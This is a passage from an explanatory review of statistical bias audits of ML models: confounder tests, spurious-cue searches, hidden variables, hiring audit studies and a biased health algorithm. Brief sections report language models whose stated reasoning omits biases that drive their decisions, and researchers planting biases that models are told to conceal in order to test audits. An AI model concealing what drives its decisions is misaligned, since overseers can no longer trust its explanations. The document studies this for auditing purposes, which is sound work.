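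Nobody expects a hospital's data to behave like this, and the theorem no longer applies if auditors assume that they don't. Spisak's test assumes that the confounder follows a smooth curve as the outcome changes, with scatter of a known shape around it. The false alarm rate then depends on how accurate that assumption is. Berrett and colleagues proved an upper limit on their method's extra false alarms. The limit depends on the error in the estimated relation between the confounder and the variable that the auditors hold fixed. In one of He and colleagues' simulations, a related test raised false alarms 21% of the time instead of 5%. Collecting more test data can make this worse, because with a large enough sample, the error in the fitted curve will trigger a false alarm.

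Many audits can avoid the problem. Shah and Peters note that their result requires the conditioning variable, which in an audit is the outcome, to be continuous. If the outcome has only two values, such as ill and healthy, auditors can test within each group. The hospital's staff could do this with a simple shuffle, without fitting a curve.

### Badly recorded confounders

The phrase "as recorded" covers a more ordinary problem, which is that controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder can leave part of its effect in place. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, as it should. Controlling instead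 for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, controlling for the ratings left a spurious link 92% of the time.

If a model's maker corrects for a confounder using a badly recorded column, much of the confounder's effect can remain in the model. Auditors who test with the same column may find nothing, because the correction has removed the model's link to that column but left its link to the real variable. To detect the remaining effect, they need a better measurement of the confounder, at least for a sample of people.

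Westfall and Yarkoni also found that moderately reliable measurements could cause more false findings than very unreliable ones, so improving poor records could make the problem worse. In *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) traced this to the assumption that the confounder and the other predictor are equally unreliable. When only the confounder is measured with error, measuring it more reliably always reduces the spurious link that remains after adjustment.

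Sometimes the records don't include the variable, and auditors have to guess it from other information, as often happens with race. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2022) shows how to calculate the largest violation of equalized odds that is possible given those guesses. If that maximum is small, auditors can rule out a large violation without the real data, but if it is large, their audit may have missed one.

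### The harm in adjusting for everything

Correcting for every variable in the records as a precaution can increase a model's bias. In *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, Sinha and Raamana (2025) found in simulations that adjusting for inappropriate variables sometimes increased the bias, as did adjusting for a true confounder. If two confounders push a model's predictions in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and removing one leaves the other with nothing to offset it. The evidence is a short conference abstract on simulated data, so it shows that the harm is possible but not how common it is. Sinha and Raamana recommend measuring the bias that remains after each combination of adjustments, instead of adjusting for every available variable.

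Adjusting for a confounder can also put information about it into the predictions. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes models that became slightly more accurate after the researchers removed the effects of sex, age and education. The researchers had expected accuracy to fall because the models had less information, and they concluded that the removal procedure had leaked information about those variables. The risk is greatest when the confounders are strongly related to the outcome and the model has many inputs. Better accuracy doesn't prove a leak, because a correction can also remove noise. Spisak's reasoning models also improved after correction, and the partial test found no remaining bias in them.

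Testing for many variables is safer than adjusting for them because it leaves the model unchanged, but it produces false alarms. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on an unbiased model, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a stricter threshold for each test lowers this chance but also reduces the tests' power.

### Why named checks are worth running

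Despite these limits, it would be foolish to skip a test that takes so little compute. Raimondo and colleagues' analyses took more than 200,000 processor-hours, nearly all of them for training models. The confounder tests required no further training, and outsiders with query access can run them too.

The tests are also easy to repeat after an update, at another hospital, or on new records with more variables. Auditors who repeat an ordinary test every month have to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) presents a test for data that keep arriving and applies it to real fairness tasks. It raised far fewer false alarms than earlier tests of this type when the auditors had to estimate the relation between two of the variables.

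Tests for a named confounder catch faults that people already know to look for, and those faults are common. All four of Spisak's uncorrected results were significant, and researchers had already reported three of the four confounders as problems in brain imaging. The fourth, scan batch, had received little attention in the Human Connectome data. Spisak could detect it because the records showed when each person was scanned and because someone thought to test for it. Those conditions will not hold for every cue a model might use.

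## Searching for cues that nobody has named

A confounder test cannot check a variable that nobody suspects or records. To find cues they haven't already listed, auditors need a way to search for spurious cues, which are input features that predict the right answer in the training data but should have no bearing on the task. One example is the traces that a scanner leaves in a hip X-ray.

High accuracy on fresh test data doesn't rule out such cues. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on them still scores well.

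### Looking for cues in explanations

Some software is meant to explain a model's predictions, for example by highlighting the parts of an X-ray that affected the result most. An auditor could look through many such explanations for anything odd. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether this works for someone who doesn't know what to look for. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

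They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs. To create faulty models, they added a cue to the training images of only one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

They then checked that each faulty model had learned its cue. They took images without the cue that the model had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured what share the model now assigned to the cue's class. A model counted as faulty if that share was above 85%, and as sound if it was below 10% for every cue.

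The study covered three types of explanation. Feature attribution produces a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined, such as stripes. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

For heat maps, the researchers used a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. If the auditor knows about the tag, a good heat map of a tagged image should highlight the tag and nothing else. On the hand X-rays, heat maps from four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 against this ideal. But heat maps from the sound models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an auditor who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a sound model relied on it.

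An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may have only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the faulty and sound models' heat maps of untagged images. If the maps looked alike, an auditor would have little reason for suspicion. The similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth, and they concluded that heat maps would not reveal an unknown tag. But 0.35 is a weak similarity by their own scale, so the heat maps did differ. The scores don't measure whether a person would find the difference suspicious.

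Concept activation revealed the tag and the stripes if the user tested for them, with fewer false alarms. If the user tested only other concepts, the results for the faulty and sound models were statistically indistinguishable. Training point ranking helped only if the user already had an image containing the cue. The blur was the hardest cue to detect, and heat maps and concept activation both detected it poorly even when the user knew about it.

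The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
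|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. Heat maps and concept activation helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the model 3 instead of 4, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. Even with a warning, only the people who saw concept activation rejected the model.

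### A reply from the same year

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues objected in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that these similarity scores are very hard to interpret. They showed that heat maps of pure noise scored almost the same as ideal ones.

They proposed replacing the human reader with a classifier, a second model that predicts from an explanation whether the first model relies on a cue. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They used 70 of each to train the classifier and the rest to test it. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the cue and the type of explanation, compared with 50% for random guessing. One of the cues was faint noise spread over the whole image, and the classifier was still right 72% to 80% of the time.

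The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Explanations do contain information about cues that people overlook, but the classifier could extract it only because it had trained on explanations from 140 models, half of which were known to rely on that cue. An auditor with a single model and no suspected cue has no such training data.

Later work adds other reasons for caution. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which heat maps stayed nearly the same after researchers randomized the model's weights, erasing what it had learned. Some cues are also invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes models that can identify a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it.

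Even an accurate heat map doesn't show whether a cue is improper. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses models that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The heat maps highlighted the markers that distinguish left from right the same way they highlighted cloudy areas in the lungs. Someone still had to know that the markers have nothing to do with the infection.

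### Ranking the columns of a dataset

Auditors can also search the data for cues that a model could exploit. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that does this before anyone trains a model. G-AUDIT gives every recorded attribute, such as age or the year of an image, two scores.

Utility measures how much knowing an attribute *A* reduces uncertainty about the label *Y*. It is based on mutual information, H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*), where H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label and H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Detectability measures how well a model can predict the attribute from the input. If a disease changes how an image looks, G-AUDIT calculates detectability separately for patients with and without the disease, so that the model can't use signs of the disease to predict the attribute.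 An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

The researchers applied G-AUDIT to 25,331 images of skin lesions, with the task of telling malignant ones from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
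| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An audit of age, sex and skin color would have missed the top three attributes, which are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. A model could still infer an image's original height even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions.

Utility scores are hard to interpret on their own, so the researchers estimated how much each attribute could hurt a model's performance. They added an artificial mark that any model could detect, varied how closely it tracked the label, and trained a model each time. Then they tested the models on images where the relationship between mark and label was reversed. In this worst case, a mark as useful as image height could reduce AUC by about 0.2.

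G-AUDIT also produced a plausible result on 5,201 passages from medical records, where the task was to recognize language that stigmatizes patients. In two of three versions of the task, the clinical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. A model could still be unfair by race or sex, because specialty is correlated with both. The obstetrics patients were all female, and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black.

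The method identifies possible shortcuts in the data but doesn't test whether a model uses them, and experts have to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a flaw or a legitimate sign of disease. It also ranks only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would automatically find cues such as the chest drains that some X-ray models have used to detect a collapsed lung, but it could do this only if someone had recorded which patients had a drain.

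Choosing the right columns matters just as much when auditors examine a model. When Roy and colleagues' audit software had the wrong columns, it missed every disparity that came from the model. The software measures how far the predictions move when it changes the chosen columns and how poorly those predictions fit the group's recorded outcomes. It compares both signals with a matched dataset that contains no disparity. The larger signal determines the diagnosis, and if both are near zero, the software reports no material disparity. It gave no warning about the wrong columns because changing an irrelevant column barely moves the predictions, which the software treats as the absence of a problem. Roy and colleagues recommend that auditors choose and justify the columns in advance and report them with the result.

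The software also cannot report two causes at once, because it can give only one answer. In a separate set of 48 runs, both the model and faulty outcome records contributed to the disparity. The software named only the model in 21 runs and only the records in the other 27.

### Having a language model propose the cues

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it is an unreliable way to find biases. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025), Rajwal, Garg and colleagues measured 11 types of bias in five models and found a correlation of less than 0.6 between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) reports that models mention subtle biases much less often than explicit ones.

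*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for biases that models don't mention when they give reasons for their decisions. A language model reads 30 sample applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes concepts that might influence a decision, such as the applicant's gender or tone. Another language model then writes two versions of each application that differ only in that concept. The audited model decides on both, and a statistical test checks whether its decisions change in one direction more often than in the other. The significance threshold gets stricter as the number of concepts grows. Finally, the search discards any concept that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

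The researchers tried this on seven language models from 2025, with three tasks: choosing job candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students. One loan application came from a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application described him or her as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the income as a sign of possible fraud and rejected the application. When it described the applicant as African American, the model treated the same income as a strength and approved the application. Overall, this model approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 percentage points more often.

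The search found 52 such effects, with an average size of 3.4 points. All the gender effects favored women, and all the race or ethnicity effects favored minorities. Researchers had already found gender and race biases by hand in the same hiring data. The search also found effects that the earlier work had not covered. One model preferred candidates who spoke Spanish for a job that didn't require it, and two preferred loan applications written in a formal tone.

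"Bias" here means any systematic influence, so someone still has to judge whether each one is improper. A clean result also doesn't rule out every influence, because the search deliberately ignores those that the model's responses acknowledge. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, far more than any of the 52 reported effects, but the search discarded this result because 79% of the model's responses cited English. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported biases in admissions, largely because its responses discuss demographic factors so openly.

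The search can miss hidden influences too. The researchers estimate that a typical run could reliably detect only effects of at least 4 to 5 points, which is larger than the average effect they found, so they probably missed others. Results also varied between runs: when they repeated the loan audit five times on one model, they found a gender bias every time but a bias for minority ethnicity only twice. In the hiring task, the search dropped 167 of its 260 proposed concepts before testing because it could not produce clean enough pairs of applications.

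A similar approach works for simpler text models. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model propose surface patterns as short computer programs, which can be run on every training example. They keep only patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Then they remove each pattern from real examples, without changing the meaning, and check whether the text model's prediction changes.

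This last step shows whether a model uses a shortcut present in its training data, which G-AUDIT cannot show. In one dataset, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the word "never" is associated with contradiction. The search confirmed that the model BERT used nine of ten suspected patterns and that another model, RoBERTa, used six. These patterns included two well-known shortcuts, negation and word overlap between the sentences. On a task about positive and negative reviews, the search found patterns in the data, but the model exploited none of them. This clean result is more informative than most because it comes with a list of what the search tested.

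### Planting cues to test the search

Researchers can test a search, like an ordinary audit, by planting a known bias. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favor certain applicants and either hide this or admit it. The search caught 34 of the 40 hidden biases, got the direction right each time, and correctly discarded all 40 that the model admitted. It missed the other six because it misclassified them as biases the model had mentioned.

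That 85% hit rate is encouraging, but the researchers took the planted biases from the search's own list of concepts. The rate therefore measures how often the search confirms a bias already on that list, not how often the list would include the right one. The researchers acknowledge that a bias nobody proposes goes untested. Rediscovering known biases is only slightly better evidence that the search can propose the right one, because a language model's training data may have described them.

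A planted cue also has to be hard to find by accident. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical language models with planted biases, including one about race. If every biased answer had been medically wrong, an auditor could have found the bias by studying the errors. The researchers therefore made the biased and ordinary answers about equally accurate. They also added random ethnicities to the ordinary questions so that a mention of ethnicity would not reveal the bias.

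Models without a planted cue are just as necessary, because they reveal false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* compares 12 methods of detecting shortcuts in medical image data. Three of them reported a shortcut when there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but only five methods detected a weak planted effect, so this rule would have missed it.

In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an automated auditor reported a bias in favor of nuclear energy in about 25% of its sessions, although nobody had planted one. *Distill to Detect* therefore counts how many independent sessions find the same bias, instead of relying on a single session. Such reports may still be correct, since a model can have biases that nobody planted.

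Planted cues may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports an audit that caught a planted word in both of its tests and flagged none of 112 legitimate criteria. But its statistical checks flagged only 6 of 68 criteria that the researchers already considered spurious, and the audit relied on a separate blind review for the rest.

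In the earlier calculation, half of the biased models were biased only through unlisted variables, and a clean audit with 95% power left a 34% chance of bias. If the auditors also ran a search that caught 85% of the unlisted biases and raised no false alarms, a clean result would leave a 9% chance. If the search never proposed half of the unlisted biases and caught 85% of the others, the chance would be 24%. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, auditors need the planted cues to be chosen by someone who has not seen the search's list.

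## How an unmeasured variable can hide bias

Auditors cannot compare groups on a fact that nobody recorded. If the groups differ on that fact, the difference can cancel out the effect of a model's bias in the audit's results. Auditors can then choose a sensible measure, collect plenty of data and still find no bias.

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans. Some applicants are strongly qualified, meaning they are very likely to repay. The model can identify them, imperfectly, from their account histories, but the auditors have only each applicant's group and the model's decision.

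| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate among the strongly qualified | 80% | 70% |
| Approval rate among the rest | 40% | 30% |
| Share who are strongly qualified | 50% | 75% |
| Approval rate overall | 60% | 60% |

An applicant from B is 10 percentage points less likely to get a loan than an equally qualified applicant from A. But more of B's applicants are strongly qualified, and this exactly offsets the difference in the overall rates. Half of A's applicants are strongly qualified, so A's overall rate is half of 80% plus half of 40%, which is 60%. Three-quarters of B's are, so B's overall rate is three-quarters of 70% plus a quarter of 30%, which is also 60%. The auditors see only the overall rates in the bottom row, and another million applications would just make them more certain that those rates are equal.

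### How large a gap can stay hidden

Let *r* be the approval rate for people in A who are not strongly qualified, *e* the effect of being strongly qualified, and *g* the gap between equally qualified people. If *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> are the shares of strongly qualified people, the overall approval rates are

A: *r* + *e* × *s*<sub>A</sub>

B: *r* − *g* + *e* × *s*<sub>B</sub>.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives an overall gap of *g* − *e*(*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>). When this is zero, the hidden gap *g* equals the variable's effect *e* times the difference in its prevalence, *s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>. Here that is 40 points times 0.25, or 10 points. If the effect differs between the groups, the rule still holds when *e* is the effect in B and *g* is the gap averaged over A's mix of applicants.

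The table shows how many points a variable can hide.

| Effect on approval | Prevalence differs by 10 points | By 25 points | By 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 20 points | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 40 points | 4 | 10 | 20 |

A weak variable can't hide a large gap by itself. To hide a 10-point gap, a variable has to change the approval rate by at least 10 points, and its prevalence has to differ between the groups by at least 10 points. But several weaker variables can hide a large gap together if they all shift the measured gap in the same direction.

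An unmeasured variable can also hide bias when an audit compares error rates instead of approval rates. Suppose a hospital's model detects 95% of severe cases and 75% of mild ones in group A, but only 85% and 65% in group B. Suppose also that 40% of A's ill patients are severe cases, compared with 90% of B's, perhaps because people in B tend to come to the hospital late. The true positive rate is then 83% in both groups, so an auditor who has no record of severity will report no difference.

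### When to adjust for a variable

If the bank's auditors obtained the missing column, they could compare applicants with the same qualifications and would find the 10-point gap. Statisticians call this kind of comparison adjusting, or controlling, for a variable. Adjusting for qualifications is appropriate here because a lender has good reason to care whether people repay. But adjusting for the wrong variable can also hide discrimination.

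*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which ruled out many of its Black employees. The Court found that a diploma had little to do with doing the job well.

Suppose a company promotes half of the employees who have diplomas and nobody else, and that 60% of its white employees and 20% of its Black employees have diplomas. It therefore promotes 30% of its white employees and 10% of its Black employees. An analyst who adjusts for diplomas by comparing only people with the same diploma status will find no gap, because the diploma rule produces the gap. The same mistake can hide deliberate discrimination. Jung and colleagues point out that American lenders used to refuse mortgages in minority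 neighborhoods, and that an analysis controlling for neighborhood would find no racial discrimination.

Auditors should adjust for a variable only if it measures something the decision ought to depend on. It is often unclear whether a variable does. A zip code may help predict whether someone will repay a loan, but it may also stand in for race. Jung and colleagues address this by using every recorded variable to estimate each person's risk, then comparing people with the same estimated risk. A zip code then counts only as far as it predicts the outcome.

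An analysis of 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City compared people with a similar estimated risk of carrying a weapon. Among them, officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people. An ordinary analysis, which controlled for every recorded variable separately, greatly understated these differences.

Even a relevant variable can reflect earlier unfairness. In a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus give the example of a disabled person who has trouble repaying a loan because employers discriminate. Adjusting for ability to repay is reasonable when auditors are asking whether the bank treats equally reliable borrowers alike, but not when they are asking whether disabled people have a fair chance of getting a loan, so auditors need to say which question they are answering.

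### Why matched pairs can also miss discrimination

Researchers who study hiring have tried to avoid the problem of missing variables by using fictitious applicants. In an audit study, they train pairs of testers, such as one Black and one white, to present similar qualifications and send both to the same employer. In a correspondence study, they send written applications that are alike except for a detail such as the name. Because the researchers control how the applicants are matched, equal treatment looks like strong evidence that employers don't discriminate.

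Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, collected the results of audit studies in three American cities.

| City | Both got an offer | Neither did | Only the white tester did | Only the Black tester did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 22 | 147 | 19 | 9 |
| Washington | 40 | 141 | 46 | 14 |
| Denver | 23 | 103 | 7 | 12 |

Heckman emphasized that employers treated the two testers alike in 75% to 87% of cases, and saw only a slight preference for white applicants. But in most of those cases neither tester got an offer, so they show little about how the employer would choose between them. The difference in offer rates was more than slight in Washington, where white testers received offers 36% of the time and Black testers 22%.

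Heckman also explained a deeper problem, which he and Siegelman had raised in 1993. Researchers can match applicants only on the qualities they control, but employers also respond to other qualities that they notice at an interview or make assumptions about. Even if these unmeasured qualities are equally good on average in both groups, they may vary more in one group, and this can hide discrimination.

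For example, suppose an employer hires anyone whose total quality reaches a set bar. Total quality is what the application shows plus an unseen part that follows a bell curve with an average of zero. The unseen part has a spread (standard deviation) of 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The employer discriminates by subtracting 1 from the total quality of everyone in group B. This table shows how often applicants in each group reach the bar.

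| Quality shown on the application | A | B | B without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 above the bar | 84% | 50% | 69% |
| At the bar | 50% | 31% | 50% |
| 1 below the bar | 16% | 16% | 31% |
| 2 below the bar | 2% | 7% | 16% |

If the researchers happen to send applications that are 1 below the bar, both groups pass about 16% of the time and they find no discrimination, even though the penalty has cut B's chances from 31% to 16%. An applicant from A needs an unseen part of at least 1, which is one standard deviation above average. An applicant from B needs at least 2 because of the penalty, but that is also one standard deviation above average, since B's standard deviation is 2. With weaker applications, the employer seems to favor B.

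The general formula for B's chance of passing is Φ[(*x* − *c* − *k*) / σ], where *x* is the quality on the application, *c* the bar, *k* the penalty and σ the spread. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a number. A study at a single quality level yields only one pass rate for each group, which isn't enough to distinguish a penalty from a difference in spread.

A smaller penalty and a smaller difference in spread can also hide bias. In one of Heckman's examples, Black applicants face a bar that is 0.25 higher and have a spread 1.5 times as large. By the same formula, both groups pass 31% of the time if the researchers send applications that are 0.5 below the bar for white applicants. Heckman warned that audits can also hide discrimination, though people often cite his critique to cast doubt on studies that found it.

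### Neumark's correction

*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) showed that researchers can separate the penalty against a group from the spread of its unseen qualities by sending applications of different quality. A better application improves a group's chances less when that spread is wider. In the example, improving the application from 1 below the bar to the bar raises A's pass rate from 16% to 50%, but B's only from 16% to 31%.

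The correction has three steps.

1. Estimate how strongly application quality affects the pass rate in each group, measured in standard deviations of the bell curve.
2. Divide A's effect by B's to find how much larger B's spread is. In the example, the answer is two.
3. Use the spreads to work out the penalty. A pass rate of 16% means that a group falls one standard deviation short of the bar, which is 1 unit for A and 2 units for B. The applications themselves fall short by only 1 unit, so the other unit must be the penalty.

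The method assumes that a given qualification improves the employer's opinion of an applicant by the same amount in both groups. This may be false, since an employer might give Black applicants less credit for the same degree. Researchers can partly check the assumption if the applications vary in several ways. If it holds, the ratio of a qualification's effect in one group to its effect in the other should be the same for every qualification. The method also assumes that the unseen qualities follow a bell curve.

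Neumark applied the correction to an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who had sent American employers résumés with typically Black or white names. The callback rate was nearly 10% for white names and about 3 points lower for Black names. A better résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Neumark estimated that the spread of unseen qualities was 15% to 37% larger among Black applicants than among white applicants, and that this difference had hidden part of the discrimination. If the spreads had been equal, the gap in callbacks would have been 5 to 9 points. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference in spread was not statistically significant.

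The correction can also make apparent discrimination disappear. In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Rich applied it to ten studies that had reported discrimination. The housing results still showed discrimination, but in the job studies, just over half of the estimates fell to nearly zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Differences in spread may therefore matter a great deal in practice. But because all ten studies had originally found discrimination, they don't show how often the correction would reveal discrimination that a study had missed.

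### Querying a model at many quality levels

Auditors who can query a model can avoid much of this difficulty. They can send it thousands of fake applications, whereas an employer might tolerate only a handful. If the model returns a score, they can compare the scores of matched applications directly, so the bar no longer matters.

If the model returns only a yes or no, auditors can improve the application in small steps until it passes. Suppose a model approves applicants from group A with a credit score of at least 620, but requires 640 from otherwise identical applicants from group B. Two matched applicants will both fail if they score 600 and both pass if they score 700. The model treats them differently only at scores from 620 to 639, so auditors who test one typical application will probably miss the difference. If they test the whole range, they will find both cutoffs without assuming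 anything about spreads.

Some models, including many language models, can give different answers to the same question. Auditors can repeat each query to such a model and look for the quality level at which each group passes half the time. In the hiring example, group A passes half the time at the bar, and group B does so at 1 above the bar. This difference equals the penalty, whatever the spreads.

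An audit that alters applications tests only the effect of what the auditors change. Kusner and Loftus note that few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so experiments can underestimate discrimination. Real applicants from group B may live in different neighborhoods or have attended different schools, and the model may penalize them for those differences.

Auditors also need to know how many real applicants fall in the range where the model treats the groups differently. A 20-point difference in cutoffs matters much more if a third of applicants have scores near 620 than if almost none do. Neumark and Rich similarly point out that differences in spread would not distort the result of a hiring study if the fake applicants matched the real ones in quality.

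### When the missing variable is the true outcome

An audit's records may contain only a stand-in for the outcome that matters. If it understates that outcome for one group, a model can predict the stand-in perfectly and still be biased.

The best-known case is a health algorithm that used spending as a proxy for illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and white patients with the same scores.

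| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Average number of chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An auditor who checked the algorithm's scores against costs would have found them well calibrated, and Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that "one could call the algorithm unbiased" by this measure. But at the 97th percentile of scores, where the hospital automatically selected patients for extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, so accurate predictions of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input.

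In a simulation, the researchers replaced selected white patients with sicker Black patients who had not been selected. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained three new models, each to predict a different outcome from the same inputs. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21% when it predicted avoidable cost, and 27% when it predicted active chronic conditions. All three models were reasonably good at predicting all three outcomes, so ordinary accuracy checks would not have revealed how much the choice of outcome affected the share of Black patients in that group. The algorithm's maker confirmed the problem in data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to try predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced this measure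 of bias by 84%.

A count of chronic conditions is also imperfect, since doctors can diagnose only the patients they see. The Black patients in this study had fewer outpatient visits than the white patients, so more of their illnesses may have gone unrecorded, and the real gap may have been larger. The researchers also compared blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol and signs of kidney failure and anemia, and Black patients were in worse health on every measure than white patients with the same score.

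### Outcomes recorded only for some people

Records can also be accurate for everyone they cover but leave out the people an auditor most needs to know about. A bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. Police only learn whether someone is carrying a weapon if they search that person.

A hospital's records can leave out many of a model's misses if the hospital tests flagged patients more often than others. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups, A and B, are ill, and the model flags 90 of them in A but only 60 in B. The hospital tests everyone the model flags and one in ten of the other patients, so it finds 1 of the 10 ill patients the model missed in A and 4 of the 40 in B. Its records show that the model caught 90 of 91 ill patients in A (99%) and 60 of 64 in B (94%). Auditors who use these records will measure a gap of about 5 points in true positive rates, although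 the real gap is 30 points.

The outcome test, a common test for bias in lending that the economist Gary Becker proposed, has a similar weakness. It compares how often borrowers in each group repay their loans. If a bank holds group B to a higher standard, its borrowers from B should be safer and repay more often. Jung and colleagues show that this test can indicate a double standard where there is none, because it averages over people with different levels of risk.

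The outcome test can also miss a double standard. Suppose applicants from group A have a 95% or 50% chance of repaying, while applicants from group B have a 95%, 85% or 50% chance. The bank lends to people from A if their chance is above 80%, but to people from B only if it is above 90%. Borrowers from both groups then repay 95% of the time, so the test shows no bias. But the bank rejects everyone in B with an 85% chance, even though it would accept them under the rule it uses for A.

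The most direct remedy is to randomly select a few people whom the model would have turned down and see what happens. A hospital can often do this by testing a random sample of patients whom the model did not flag. But a bank would have to make some loans it expects to lose money on, and police can't decently search people at random to complete their records. In such cases, auditors have to estimate how much the missing information could change their conclusion.

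### Asking what could conceal a bias

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured variable would have to be to change a conclusion. Researchers usually run one after finding a bias, to see whether an unmeasured variable could explain it away.

In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) simulated 10,000 loan applicants and built in direct discrimination by gender. They then drew a causal graph, a diagram with arrows showing which variables affect which, and marked the routes by which gender should not influence a decision. On their main measure, 43% of decisions would have changed if gender had changed along those routes, above their limit of 5%. The finding of bias held when they added a hidden variable and increased its strength, as the bottom of the confidence interval never fell below about 21%.

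A mistake in the graph could also produce a clean result. Leaving out the arrow that ran directly from gender to the decision lowered the figure from 43% to 1.2%, the same as in data without discrimination. The data still contained the discrimination, but the graph no longer represented it.

After a clean audit, it is useful to ask what could be hiding a bias, and the rule from the loan example gives a simple way to answer. Auditors first decide how large a gap would matter, say 5 points. They then list the combinations of effect and prevalence difference that could hide it, such as an effect of 20 points and a prevalence difference of 25 points.

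Auditors can compare a possible unrecorded variable with the variables they did record. Suppose that having a steady job raises the approval rate by 30 points and is 10 points more common in one group. An unrecorded variable like that could hide a bias of only 3 points. If having a steady job is the strongest variable in the records, an unrecorded one would have to be considerably stronger to hide a bias of 5 points. When approval rates are equal, the hidden bias is against the group in which the unrecorded qualification is more common.

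### Using records from before a treatment existed

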